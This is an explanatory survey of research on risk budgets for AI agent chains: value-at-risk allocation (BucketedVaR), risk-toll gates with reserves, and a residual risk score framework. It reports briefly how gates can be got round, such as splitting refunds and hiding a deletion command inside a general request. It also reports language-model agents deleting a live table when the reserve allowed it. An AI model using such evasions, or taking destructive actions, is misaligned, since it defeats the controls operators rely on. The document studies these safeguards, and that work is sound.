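A contract calculation starts from a fixed chain of components, but developers can often choose among several agents for the same part of a task. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives a method for finding a low-risk combination of agents. The method divides a total permitted risk, or risk budget, among the agents in a chain and gives the largest shares to the agents that benefit most.

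They represent the task as an agent graph. Each node is a stage of the task, each edge is an agent that takes the work from one stage to the next, and each path from start to finish is a possible plan. No edge leads back to an earlier stage. In one of their examples, a system has to plot a country's literacy rates over five decades. It can get the figures from UNESCO or the World Bank. Each source has one agent that fetches the figures and another that writes the plotting program, so the graph has four agents and two paths.

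Every agent has a loss function that assigns a number to the record of its behaviour, with higher numbers for worse behaviour. In the literacy example, the loss measures how much information the agent invented. For a drone, the loss is the negative of its smallest distance to an obstacle, so a closer approach means a greater loss.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Average losses can hide rare disasters, so Shabadi and Alur use two measures of the worst outcomes. The value-at-risk at level α is the lowest limit that the loss L exceeds with probability at most α:

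VaR_α(L) = the smallest q for which P(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose a payment agent loses nothing in 940 of 1,000 runs, €100 in 50 runs and €10,000 in 10 runs. Its value-at-risk at the 5% level is €100, because only 1% of runs lose more than that. It would still be €100 if the ten worst runs lost €1 million each.

The conditional value-at-risk does reflect the size of those losses. It is the average loss in the worst α share of runs:

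CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_γ(L) dγ.

The worst 5% of the payment agent's runs are the 10 that lose €10,000 and 40 that lose €100, so their average loss is €2,080. If the 10 worst runs lost €1 million each, the average would be about €200,000.

Limiting the probability of a violation is a special case of limiting value-at-risk. If a run's loss is 1 when it has a violation and 0 otherwise, the value-at-risk is 0 exactly when the probability of a violation is at most α.

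### The largest loss or the total

Shabadi and Alur define the loss of a chain as the largest loss of any agent in it. This suits the drone, because keeping well clear of obstacles in the second room does not make up for a near miss in the first. Any limit on the chain's loss therefore also applies to each agent's loss.

A total is the better choice when harm accumulates. If five agents each disclose the records of ten different customers, the largest loss from any single agent is ten records, but the company has exposed 50 customers. Likewise, ten losses of €100 cost as much as one loss of €1,000.

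Some tasks need both a sum and a maximum. In BoxRelay, one of the paper's benchmarks, a battery-powered player carries two boxes through simulated rooms, one after the other. The time spent carrying a box adds up, even if two agents carry it in turn. The battery recharges between boxes, so the loss of the whole plan is the longer of the two carrying times.

The union bound also applies to totals. If each agent exceeds its own limit qᵢ with probability at most αᵢ, the total exceeds q₁ + … + q_m with probability at most α₁ + … + α_m. This limit can be far too high, because it allows for every agent coming close to its own limit in the same run.

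### How BucketedVaR divides the budget

For the largest loss, the union bound gives

VaR_α(max(L₁, …, L_m)) ≤ max(VaR_α₁(L₁), …, VaR_α_m(L_m)),

where the shares α₁ to α_m add up to α. The inequality holds for any division of the budget, so the developer can look for the one that gives the lowest limit. Ray's gate, by contrast, allows every step the same share, δ/H.

Suppose one agent collects information from a company's files and a second writes a reply to a customer. Reviewers score how seriously each agent exposes personal data, from 0 to 100. The permitted risk is 4%, and the value-at-risk figures below are invented:

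| Collector's share | Collector's value-at-risk | Writer's share | Writer's value-at-risk | Limit for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 4% | 12 | 90 |
| 1% | 70 | 3% | 15 | 70 |
| 2% | 50 | 2% | 18 | 50 |
| 3% | 30 | 1% | 20 | 30 |
| 4% | 20 | 0% | 40 | 40 |

With equal shares of 2%, the developer can state that both scores stay at or below 50 with at least 96% probability. Giving the collector 3% and the writer 1% lowers that limit to 30 at the same probability, without any change in the agents' behavior.

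Trying every division is impractical for longer chains. There are about 26 billion ways to divide 100 units of budget among eight agents. Shabadi and Alur's algorithm, BucketedVaR, avoids this by working through the graph one node at a time:

1. It divides the budget α into d equal units.
2. At each node, for each amount of budget used so far, it considers every agent that leads to the node and every way to divide that amount between this agent and the path before it.
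3. It estimates the agent's value-at-risk at its share and compares it with the limit for the earlier path. The larger figure is the limit for the extended path.
4. It keeps the path with the lowest limit, along with the outputs that the path produced.

In the example, the algorithm stores the collector's five figures, then tries the five divisions in the table. The last node's entry for the full budget gives the chosen path and its limit.

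BucketedVaR runs each agent on the stored outputs of the agents before it because an agent's loss depends on its input, as with the payer that the developer had tested only on domestic invoices. If the developer later replaces the collector, they must test the writer again.

The algorithm can still choose a poor path because it keeps only the one with the lowest limit so far. Suppose collector A has a limit of 25 and collector B has a limit of 30, but A's notes contain more customers' names. The writer's value-at-risk is 60 with A's notes and 35 with B's. The algorithm discards B at the middle node and returns a limit of 60, which is valid for the path through A, but the path through B would have had a limit of 35.

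### The origin in vehicle planning

*An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) introduced this kind of division, calling it risk allocation, and tested it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle. Risk allocation is part of chance-constrained planning, which optimizes a plan while keeping its probability of failure below a set limit.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates how to divide a risk budget with the example of a racing car that may crash with a probability of at most 0.1% per race. Driving closer to the wall shortens the route at a corner, but on a straight it saves no time and wastes permitted risk. A good driver therefore accepts more risk at the corner and less on the straight.

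Later in 2008, *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams) gave an algorithm that starts with equal shares of risk and computes the best plan for them. It then moves some of the unused risk from places where the plan stays clear of its safety margin to places where the margin restricts the plan, and repeats the process. On 237 random problems with a 5% risk limit, the plans failed 3.8% of the time on average. An older, more cautious method failed less than 0.001% of the time, but its plans cost almost four times as much.

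Equal shares can also leave much of the permitted risk unused. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a controller with equal shares stayed far below its 3% risk limit, while one with optimised shares came close to the limit. Control researchers still divide risk with the union bound, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

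*Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon* (Williams and Ono, 2010) extended the method to several agents that share one risk limit. A central program sets a penalty per unit of risk, and each agent chooses how much risk to take given that penalty. The program adjusts the penalty until the agents' total risk fits the limit. The result is the same as if one program had planned for all the agents.

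These planners calculate the risk of each manoeuvre by assuming that disturbances such as wind follow a normal distribution. Developers of AI agents usually have less information about the risks. Shabadi and Alur treat the agents as black boxes and estimate the losses from sample runs.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* limits the error from sampling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen path exceeds the returned limit in at most a share α + γ of runs, where

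γ = N × √(ln(2(d + 1)²N²/δ) / (2n)).

Here N is the number of nodes, n is the number of sample runs used for each estimate, and δ is the chance that the samples are misleading. The theorem doesn't require the losses to be independent.

The extra term γ can be large. The paper's largest benchmark graph has 13 nodes, and the researchers used 100 units and 10,000 samples. With these settings, γ is 39 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a 10% risk budget guarantees only that the risk is at most 49%. Reducing γ to one percentage point would take about 15 million samples per estimate.

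A developer can get a much better guarantee by testing the chosen path on new, complete runs. Shabadi and Alur did this with 10,000 runs in the same benchmark. The loss exceeded the limit in 8.8% of them, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 9.3%. The algorithm is therefore most useful for finding a path, while the evidence for the path's risk comes from the new runs.

The second theorem bounds the gap between the result and the best possible one. It assumes that the agents' losses are independent and that the numbers of samples and units grow indefinitely. Under these assumptions, the returned limit is no higher than the loss that the best path exceeds with probability α − α²/2. For a 10% budget, that probability is 9.5%.

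To see why, suppose the agents exceed a common limit with probabilities α₁ to α_m, which add up to α. If their losses are independent, the probability that none exceeds it is

(1 − α₁) × … × (1 − α_m) ≤ e^(−α) < 1 − α + α²/2.

The probability that at least one agent exceeds the limit is therefore more than α − α²/2, so the union bound of α overstates it by less than α²/2.

The theorem's condition is stricter than ordinary independence because an agent's loss must also have the same distribution whichever path leads to it. This rules out the case of the two collectors. Using losses that measure behaviour, such as safety or privacy, rather than success at the task does not guarantee that the independence condition holds, although Shabadi and Alur argue that it does. A drone that leaves the first room too fast may pass too close to an obstacle in the second, and a confusing source may lead both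 the fetching agent and the plotting agent to invent figures.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 16-Rooms, agents steer a point through a grid of rooms with obstacles. DroneNav is a variant with a choice between larger and smaller obstacles. In Fetch, a robot arm picks up an object and moves it along one of two routes. The results for a 10% budget were:

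| Benchmark | Limit from BucketedVaR | Limit from testing each path directly | New runs above the BucketedVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | −0.330 | −0.330 | 10.2% |
| 16-Rooms | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 8.8% |
| Fetch | 0.348 | 0.339 | 9.1% |
| BoxRelay | 176 steps | 175 steps | 9.1% |

The algorithm chose the same path as direct testing in every benchmark, and DroneNav's 10.2% is within sampling error of 10%. But these graphs are small, with 16 paths in 16-Rooms and two in Fetch. A fast search matters much more for a task with 20 successive two-way choices, which has about a million paths.

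For 16-Rooms, the algorithm may be slower than testing every path. The published version draws new samples for each division it tries, which would take about 800 million agent runs with 100 units and 10,000 samples, compared with 1.28 million for testing all 16 paths. Reusing samples would avoid most of the algorithm's runs.

In the best division for 16-Rooms, the eight agents' shares ranged from zero to 2.3%, compared with 1.25% each under an equal split. If an agent's share is zero, its limit must be at least its largest possible loss, but the algorithm can only use the largest loss in its samples. After 10,000 runs, a worse loss could still have a probability of up to 0.03%, at 95% confidence. When the budget is divided into only five units, at least three of the eight agents get no share, and the limits for 16-Rooms were poor.

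The limits stayed accurate for simulated chains of up to 40 agents. Shabadi and Alur built these chains by combining independent runs of the original eight agents, so the test measures the effect of chain length but not of dependence.

They tested dependence separately, with artificial losses of the form

Lᵢ = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) Xᵢ,

where C is a random number shared by all the agents and Xᵢ is one that belongs to agent i. They report reasonable results up to ρ = 0.5. The correlation between two agents' losses is ρ², so this corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25.

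Correlation makes the limit too cautious but still safe. If ten agents with such losses share a 10% budget equally, the true probability that at least one exceeds the limit is about 8.4% at ρ = 0.5, compared with 9.6% for independent losses. However, the excess caution can lead to choosing the wrong path if the losses on one path are more strongly correlated than those on another.

The estimates of conditional value-at-risk are less safe because they can miss the most extreme losses. BucketedVaR averages the limits for budgets of one to d units. For the payment agent, if a 5% budget were divided into five units, all five limits would be €100, so the estimate would be €100 instead of €2,080. With 100 units, it would be €1,981. The limits may also come from different paths, so their average may not apply to the path the algorithm returns. In 16-Rooms at the 5% level, 3.5% of new runs exceeded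 the algorithm's estimate, compared with 1.3% for the direct estimate.

### Use with language-model agents

Shabadi and Alur did not test language-model agents, although the literacy example involves them. The union bound would still apply, but the losses are harder to measure because a judge has to estimate how much an agent invented, while a simulator can report a drone's exact distance from a wall. If the judge gives a low score to a serious exposure in up to 1% of each agent's runs, the 4% risk in the example with the collector and the writer could be as high as 6%.

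Sampling is also expensive. 16-Rooms has 16 agents, so testing each one 10,000 times takes 160,000 runs. At 10 cents a run, that would cost $16,000, and the developer would have to repeat much of it after replacing an early agent. Small risk budgets require large samples. If 20 agents share a 1% risk budget equally, each gets 0.05%, and an agent exceeds a limit set at that level only once in 2,000 runs on average.

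The graph must also list the possible plans in advance, but many language-model agents choose each step as they go. A developer could represent retries by adding a separate stage for each attempt, up to a fixed number. The algorithm would still choose one path before the run starts, so it could not switch to a safer agent after an early warning.

Language models' failures are probably more strongly correlated than those in the artificial test. In a two-stage pipeline for analysing network attacks, Li measured an average correlation of 0.30 between failures at the two stages. In the example with ten equal shares, ρ = 0.5 gives a correlation of only about 0.03 between two agents' failures, because losses that are correlated overall may rarely be extreme together. Using a different model for each stage did not noticeably reduce the correlation in Li's tests, which suggests that some inputs are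 hard at both stages.

At Li's average correlation, two stages that each fail 5% of the time have a combined risk of 8.3%. The union bound gives 10%, which is still a useful limit, but the gap could become much larger over many stages. Ono and colleagues expect the union bound to be fairly accurate for vehicles because hitting one obstacle rarely coincides with hitting another. With AI agents, however, a single misleading document can affect every agent that reads it.

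*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on language-model agents. The method adds up costs instead of taking the largest. Written rules and a language model assign each step a cost, for example for sending personal data outside the company. The whole run has a budget of 20 cost units. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs and averages the costs of roughly the costliest 5%. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another action. After an approved step, it subtracts its cost from the budget.

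On one security benchmark, the method lowered the average success rate of attacks in the user's request from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of attacks hidden in tool results from 48.6% to 29.7%. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to 3.9%, while the agent's task score rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. The sampling and scoring increased computation to 2.34 times that of an agent without a defence.

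These rates are measured, and no limit on them has been proven. The system divides the cost budget among the steps but not the 5% probability, so even if the sampled costs are accurate, each step may have up to a 5% chance of exceeding the remaining budget. Over 20 steps, the union bound on the chance of exceeding it at least once is 100%. The costs come from hand-set weights and a model's judgment, so staying within 20 units does not limit harm to a known amount. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a shared budget for a fleet of agents and describes cautiously assigning costs to related effects as the central open problem.

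## Risk tolls: pricing each action against a reserve

A budget for an agent's actions can also be set in money. Insurers put a price on uncertain losses and hold a reserve to pay for them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to single actions. Before an agent does anything with an outside effect, a gate calculates a price, or toll, for the risk that the action adds. The action runs only if the remaining reserve covers the toll, which the gate then deducts. That paper is purely theoretical, but *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) builds and tests such a gate.

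The toll compares the action with a safe default, which serves the same purpose but commits the operator to less. For sending an email, the default might be saving a draft. For paying an invoice, it might be preparing the payment for a person to approve. The insurance contract fixes the defaults in advance, so the operator can't pick whichever one gives the lowest toll. If ρ measures risk, the toll of an action a is

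toll(a) = ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after the safe default).

Both losses cover the rest of the episode and assume that the agent follows the same plan afterwards. The gate sets negative tolls to zero, so an agent can't build up reserve by taking actions that lower risk.

For ρ, Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure,

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γL)),

where L is the loss and γ sets how heavily large losses count. Suppose the office assistant wants to pay a €1,000 invoice that has a 2% chance of being fake, in which case the money is lost. The average loss is €20, but with γ = 0.002 per euro the risk is €60. If waiting for approval would certainly cost €10 in late fees, the toll is €50. For a €5,000 invoice with the same 2% chance, the risk is about €3,045, fifty times as high for five times the money. The choice of γ therefore matters a great deal to the price.

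### Why the risk measure must be nested

A gate that applies a risk measure from scratch at each step can contradict its earlier ranking. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example with two steps, each of which goes up or down. The final cost is 100 if the steps go in different directions and zero if they go the same way. The chance of going up is either 40% at both steps or 60% at both, and nobody knows which. The risk measure is the higher of the two expected costs.

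| Time of assessment | Expected cost if "up" has 40% | Expected cost if "up" has 60% | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a first step up | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| After a first step down | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| At the start | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Suppose the alternative to the gamble is a certain loss of 50. At the start, the gamble's risk is 48, so a planner using this measure would accept it. After the first step, its risk is 60 whichever way that step went, so the planner would then prefer the certain loss.

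Nesting removes the contradiction. The planner first calculates the risk after each possible first step, then applies the measure to those results instead of the final costs. Both results are 60, so the risk at the start is also 60, and the certain cost looks better at both times. In general, the nested risk at step t is

ρₜ(L) = σₜ(ρₜ₊₁(L)),

where σₜ is a risk measure that looks one step ahead. If one plan is no riskier than another in every situation at step t + 1, it is also no riskier at step t, because σₜ never gives a higher result when all its inputs are lower or equal. This property is called time consistency.

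Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share of runs, has the same problem if a planner recalculates it at each step. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that nesting it can make a planner far too cautious. In one example, the planner accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a plan with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. The worst 10% at each step contains only the path towards that loss, so the nested measure treats the loss as certain. Nesting also leaves some plans tied, and *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that a plan can be optimal under nested conditional value-at-risk at the start but not later.

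The entropic measure avoids this build-up of caution. The logarithm at one step cancels the exponential at the step before, so nesting the measure gives the same result as applying it once to the final loss.

### Splitting an action does not lower the total toll

An agent might try to avoid a high toll by splitting a large refund into small ones. To prevent this, the gate adds up related actions within an underwriting boundary, such as all refunds by one company in one currency during one week. Let E be the total exposure so far, here the money refunded, and let Φ(E) be the total toll for that exposure. An action that raises the exposure from E₀ to E₁ costs Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀). For three actions, the total toll is

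[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + [Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₂)] = Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₀).

The terms in the middle cancel, so for any number of actions the total depends only on the starting and ending exposure.

In one test, Chen uses a schedule that charges nothing for the first $50 of refunds and $1.50 for every further dollar. With a reserve of $500, three refunds would go as follows:

| Proposed refund | Total refunded if allowed | Toll | Result |
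|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $75 | Allowed, $425 of reserve left |
| $150 | $250 | $300 − $75 = $225 | Allowed, $200 left |
| $250 | $500 | $675 − $300 = $375 | Blocked |

The three tolls add up to $675, the same as for a single $500 refund. The gate would block the single refund, but splitting it lets $250 through before the reserve runs short. Ten refunds of $50 would let $350 through. The reserve still covers the tolls on that money, so the budget limit holds, but the customer has received most of a refund that the gate would have blocked. Chen's remedy is to price the whole bundle before any part of it runs. To do this, the gate must identify which later refunds belong to the bundle, and an agent that proposes one refund at a time may not reveal that.

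The cancellation is simple arithmetic. It is harder to justify the assumption that future losses depend on earlier actions only through the total exposure and any other facts the contract records. Refunding $500 to one suspicious account adds as much exposure as refunding $50 to each of ten regular customers, but the risk is different. If the contract doesn't record who received the money, the toll is the same for both.

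### What the reserve guarantees

The gate can't calculate exact tolls, so it deducts an upper estimate from the reserve for each action. Chen proves that if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, then with that same probability the true tolls of the executed actions add up to no more than the starting reserve. This holds because the gate never deducts more than the reserve contains, so the estimates can't add up to more than the starting reserve, and the true tolls are no higher than the estimates.

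A toll measures added risk, so this result doesn't directly limit the money lost. *Insuring Every Action* gives a version that does. Let αₛ be the maximum probability, given everything that happened before, that action s causes an extra loss larger than the amount the gate set aside for it. If the αₛ add up to at most α, the union bound implies that the total extra loss stays within the reserve with probability at least 1 − α.

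Chen proposes conformal prediction for setting the estimates. With α = 5% and 20 actions, this method needs as many examples as Ray's gate and is just as vulnerable to feedback. Chen says a gate whose tolls influence the agent needs an adaptive form of calibration, and leaves for later work a general proof that covers agents that try to exploit it.

In the remaining 5% of cases, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss, so an agent with a €500 reserve could lose €600 or €6 million. The gate doesn't refund the toll when an action turns out to be harmless. If each payment carries a €50 toll, the agent must stop after ten, even if all ten were correct. If the operator refills the reserve every day, the €500 limit and the 5% failure probability both apply per day, and the limit could fail on about 18 days a year.

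Chen also explicitly does not claim that tolls make an agent safer overall. An agent whose reserve is too small to cover one action's toll may cause harm another way, or may stop because it has no safer way to do the task.

### The authority frontier

*Insuring Every Action* sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding records and small payments run without a toll. Each of the other four classes has a fixed default. A reversible change becomes a preview, an irreversible deletion becomes a log entry, a large payment becomes a draft for approval, and a commitment to an outside party goes to a person.

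The agent never holds the passwords for the tools. When the reserve covers an action, the gate issues a permit that is valid only if the action and the relevant data haven't changed when the action runs. This would have stopped Besanson's purchasing agent from using an approval for an order that had since changed. Agents within the same boundary share one ledger, so two of them can't spend the same reserve.

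The authority frontier plots how much the agent may do at each level of reserve. For a starting reserve B, it is the average over runs of

(weight of the actions that the gate allows) / (weight of all the priced actions that the agent proposes).

The weights depend on the class of an action and, in most of the tests, the amount of money involved. Chen calculated the frontier for simulated refund requests in five scenarios. Refusing legitimate requests also counts as a loss, so a gate that blocks everything doesn't automatically get the best score.

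| Reserve | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A fixed limit on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287. The toll gate roughly halved that loss at a similar level of authority. This is the paper's best evidence that tolls can separate useful actions from harmful ones, but it comes from five scenarios with invented losses.

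The reserve needed to release half the authority was 289 for these refunds, 576 for shop tasks from τ-bench, 1,014 for its airline tasks and 6,457 for database work. Chen attributes the differences to how hard each domain's most costly actions are to undo. One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but it also gives a maximum release of 55% within the tested range, which fits the lower figure. The shop and airline results come from replaying 30 recorded runs each, so they can't show what the agents would have done after an action was blocked.

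On the database frontier, only a narrow range of reserves allowed some changes but no destruction. Chen replayed 360 recordings from three language models at different levels of reserve. Up to a reserve of 5,250, the gate allowed no priced action, so the loss was zero, as it would be under a complete ban. At 6,500, 53% of runs carried out a destructive action, and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without a gate.

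In a further test, the three models worked on a live database in 150 runs covering two clean-up tasks. With a reserve of 500, the gate prevented the loss of a table that was still in use in all 30 runs with safe defaults. This confirms that the software worked, but it is little evidence that the tolls were accurate, because the toll for deleting the table was about 6,359, far more than the reserve. With a reserve of 6,500, the two GPT models each deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. A larger reserve permits more harm, and how much occurs depends on the model.

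None of these experiments tested whether losses exceed the reserved amounts as rarely as the guarantee requires. Chen lists that check as future work.

### Who supplies the loss model

The gate needs a probability distribution of losses for every action and its default. Chen suggests getting it from a simulator, a causal model or recordings of earlier runs. Rare, expensive failures are the hardest to estimate from these sources, and they largely determine the toll. For the €1,000 invoice, doubling the chance of fraud from 2% to 4% raises the risk from €60 to €114.

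Such estimates can be far apart. *Insuring Every Action* prices deleting a table at about 6,359 in its live database test and at 1,000 in a separate set of stress tests. The actual loss in the live test was $1,350, so the higher price was almost five times the loss and the lower one would not have covered it. The two setups differ, but an operator with a new database would have to decide which setup it resembles.

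Insurers have little experience pricing this risk. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li names sparse records of what agents did and their unpredictable behaviour as the main difficulties. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), the reasoning behind the estimated loss was fully accepted in 53.7% of 300 reviewed coding episodes and partly accepted in the rest. Partly sound reasoning may be enough for deciding which runs to inspect, but a reserve must be an amount that the loss will rarely exceed.

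The gate must also identify what an action does. In one stress test, an agent hid a command to delete a table inside a general database request. A simple version of the gate assigned it a toll of 230 instead of 1,000 and let it run. A stricter version checked the command itself and blocked it, but this version covers only the command patterns in the test.

### When the safe default is not safe

The toll doesn't include the loss that the default itself causes. If waiting for approval would cost the company €1,000 because a discount expires, and acting at once would also lose €1,000, the toll is zero. An agent could lose money this way at every step without using any reserve, and the guarantee would still hold, because it covers only loss beyond the default's.

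The calculation also assumes that the agent follows the same plan after the default as after the action. In the live tests with a reserve of 500, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further priced proposals after their first block, depending on the model and the task. If blocked agents tend to try something worse, the loss after the default is higher than calculated, and the toll is too high. Ray's formula for the best gate includes this effect as the extra future cost of a block.

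Charging no toll for default outcomes can reward an operator for using a model that doesn't work. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers a contract that treats an unreadable tool call as a safe outcome with no toll. A successful step is worth 1,350 to the operator but incurs an average toll of 7,131, for a net loss of about 5,781. A failed step incurs no toll and costs only 500 in lost work, so the operator does better with a model that always fails. A fee of about 5,281 per failure would remove this advantage. Lower tolls would also help, since the tolls were about five times the actual losses.

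### Harm that crosses a boundary

The result on splitting holds only within one boundary. In another of Chen's examples, each boundary allows $100 of refunds free and charges a toll of 50 cents for each further dollar. An operator who spreads $1,000 over ten new sessions, each with its own boundary, pays nothing. The remedy is to add up the refunds of all sessions under common control and charge 50 cents per dollar on the total. The toll is then $500 however the operator divides the money. The insurer must be able to tell that the sessions belong together, even if the operator uses different companies or agents. To stop the refunds as well as charge for them, the gate must check the combined total before each action.

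Separate reserves also weaken the overall guarantee. If ten boundaries each have a reserve of €500 and a 5% failure probability, the guarantee for the whole organisation is only a limit of €5,000 with a failure probability of up to 50%.

Adding up exposure doesn't help when an action in one boundary makes an action in another more dangerous. Suppose an assistant changes a supplier's bank details in the company's records and later pays that supplier's invoice. The change is reversible and has a low toll, and the payment looks routine, but if the new details belong to a thief, the money is lost. The original definition of the toll could account for this risk, because it compares losses over the rest of the episode, but only if the loss model for the records boundary includes the payments that depend on those records.

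## FRIESA-K: from a failure path to a residual risk score

The thief's bank details cause a loss only when the assistant uses them for a payment, so the harm depends on how an error passes from one part of the system to another. Karim and colleagues object that tools like AgentSpec don't track residual risk along such a path, and they give the whole path a single residual risk score. Traditional accident analysis traces the path without quantifying the risk, while statistical estimates of rare losses usually leave out the steps between the threat and the loss.

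The framework has two parts: CPSAINT, which describes the failure path, and FRIESA-K, which turns that path into a residual risk score. The score can help a developer compare safeguards on the same path, but it does not give an upper bound on the probability of harm.

### Seven layers and five kinds of failure

CPSAINT divides every system into the same seven layers. For the office assistant, they might look like this:

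| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical state | The computer that runs the assistant |
| Sensors (for software, incoming connections) | The link to the inbox |
| Data | The supplier's bank details |
| Compute | The model's decisions and the tools' code |
| Actuators | The bank transfer |
| Environment | Suppliers, users and regulations |
| Time | Deadlines and the order of events |

A failure in a layer takes one of five forms: corruption, delay, omission, replay (an old message arrives again) or coupling abuse, apparently the misuse of a link between components. A path lists the affected layers in order, with the form of failure in each. The path for the thief's bank details might be

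data (corruption) → compute (corruption) → actuators (corruption),

because the false record makes the assistant choose the wrong account, and the transfer then goes there. The developer specifies which layers can pass failures to which others, and a path is valid if every step follows one of these links.

The layers are fairly coarse for software. An agent's planning and its tools' code both belong to the compute layer, so a failure that spreads from one to the other stays within that layer. Karim and colleagues accept that some applications will need finer divisions. Developers also have to find failure paths largely by hand, and any path they miss gets no score.

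### The formula

The score of a path is

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K.

- F is the frequency of the threat during the period considered.
- Rᵢ is reachability, the degree to which the threat can reach the path.
- E is exploitability, the technical feasibility of the attack.
- S is the severity of the final consequence.
- A is amplification, the extent to which the impact spreads across layers.
- K is the effectiveness of the controls.

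Suppose the assistant's company receives ten forged requests a month to change a supplier's bank details. Half of them reach the assistant, and 20% of those would cause a loss without controls. Each loss is €5,000, and the extra work of checking other payments adds 20%, so A is 1.2. The numerator is then €6,000 a month. If K is 3, the score is an expected loss of €2,000 a month.

K compares the same path with and without the controls:

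K = P(catastrophe without the controls) / P(catastrophe with the controls).

Both probabilities are for a fixed time window. They come from a Markov chain, as in ProbGuard, but this one runs in continuous time. Its states record whether the system is safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and whether operators can observe its condition. K is 3 if the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and 1 if they have no effect. If a control makes catastrophe impossible, like an exact gate for a spending cap, K is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

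A reduction from 0.3% to 0.1% also gives a K of 3, so K does not reflect how high the risk is, and the other factors must. In the example, the 20% must therefore be the probability of a loss without controls. If it were only the probability that a forged request deceives the assistant, and 30% of deceptions would lead to a loss, the score would be more than three times too high. Karim and colleagues describe exploitability as "conditional technical feasibility", which could mean either probability.

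They also add a penalty for poor oversight. It equals a chosen weight multiplied by the expected time the system spends in a damaged but not yet catastrophic state that operators can't observe.

### A warehouse robot and a banking agent

Karim and colleagues apply the framework to two invented cases. In the first, a corrupted sensor reading gives a warehouse robot false data, and the robot decides too late and may hit something. In the second, a corrupted record or planted instruction misleads a banking agent that handles loan documents, and a late review lets the error affect the bank's dealings with the customer. Both calculations cover a window of 0.75 seconds.

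| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Catastrophe probability with controls | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Catastrophe probability without controls (K × the row above) | 77.3% | 29.9% |
| Score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Average score in 5,000 simulations | 2,553,038 | 954,231 |
| 95th percentile in the simulations | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

The controls prevent about a third of the robot's catastrophes and a quarter of the banking agent's. The simulations inject a failure at the start of the path, so 50.6% is the chance of a collision after that failure, not during ordinary work.

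Karim and colleagues say the scores are comparative and do not represent monetary losses or physical damage. The difference between the robot's score and the banking agent's mostly reflects the severity and amplification values they entered. They set severity at 1.8 million and amplification at 1.65 for the robot, compared with 0.9 million and 1.25 for the banking agent. The product of these two factors is 2.64 times as high for the robot, and its final score is 2.65 times as high, because the remaining factors, including K, almost cancel out.

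The average simulated scores are within 1.3% of the direct calculations, which suggests that the software applies the formula correctly but isn't evidence that the inputs are right. The scores vary widely because the simulation varies the uncertain inputs. Karim and colleagues report that this uncertainty doesn't reverse the order of the two cases, which is true of the averages. But if the scores varied independently and followed lognormal distributions, the banking agent would score higher than the robot in about one in five draws.

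### Weakened controls and a short window

Karim and colleagues also tested the effect of weakening one control at a time. The robot's score rose most when they weakened failure response or detection. For the banking agent, weaker detection had the largest effect, while weaker response and recovery had little effect.

Such comparisons are the best use of the framework. A developer who can make only one improvement might want to know whether to detect corrupt data earlier or to stop unsafe actions faster. Both options concern the same path, so errors in severity and amplification cancel out in the ratio of the two scores. Apart from the oversight penalty, that ratio equals the ratio of the two catastrophe probabilities, so the developer could compare those probabilities directly.

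The comparison still depends on the transition rates in the Markov chain and on how strongly each control changes them. Karim and colleagues set up the robot's model so that small improvements in containment and recovery greatly reduce the risk. The finding that a fast response matters most for the robot therefore partly follows from that choice.

A window of 0.75 seconds makes sense for a robot that must brake before a collision. Loan processing takes much longer, and the paper describes the window there as a short slice of the agent's operation. K could be very different over a longer period. If catastrophes occurred at constant rates that match the banking agent's figures, the probability of catastrophe within ten seconds would be 99.1% without controls and 96.5% with them, so K would fall from 1.34 to 1.03. The decline might be smaller in the paper's model, which allows for recovery.

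The short window also makes the oversight penalty negligible. Under the printed formula, with the banking agent's weight of 0.9, the penalty can be at most 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, while the score is 966,412. Weakening the controls that make failures visible therefore hardly changed either score.

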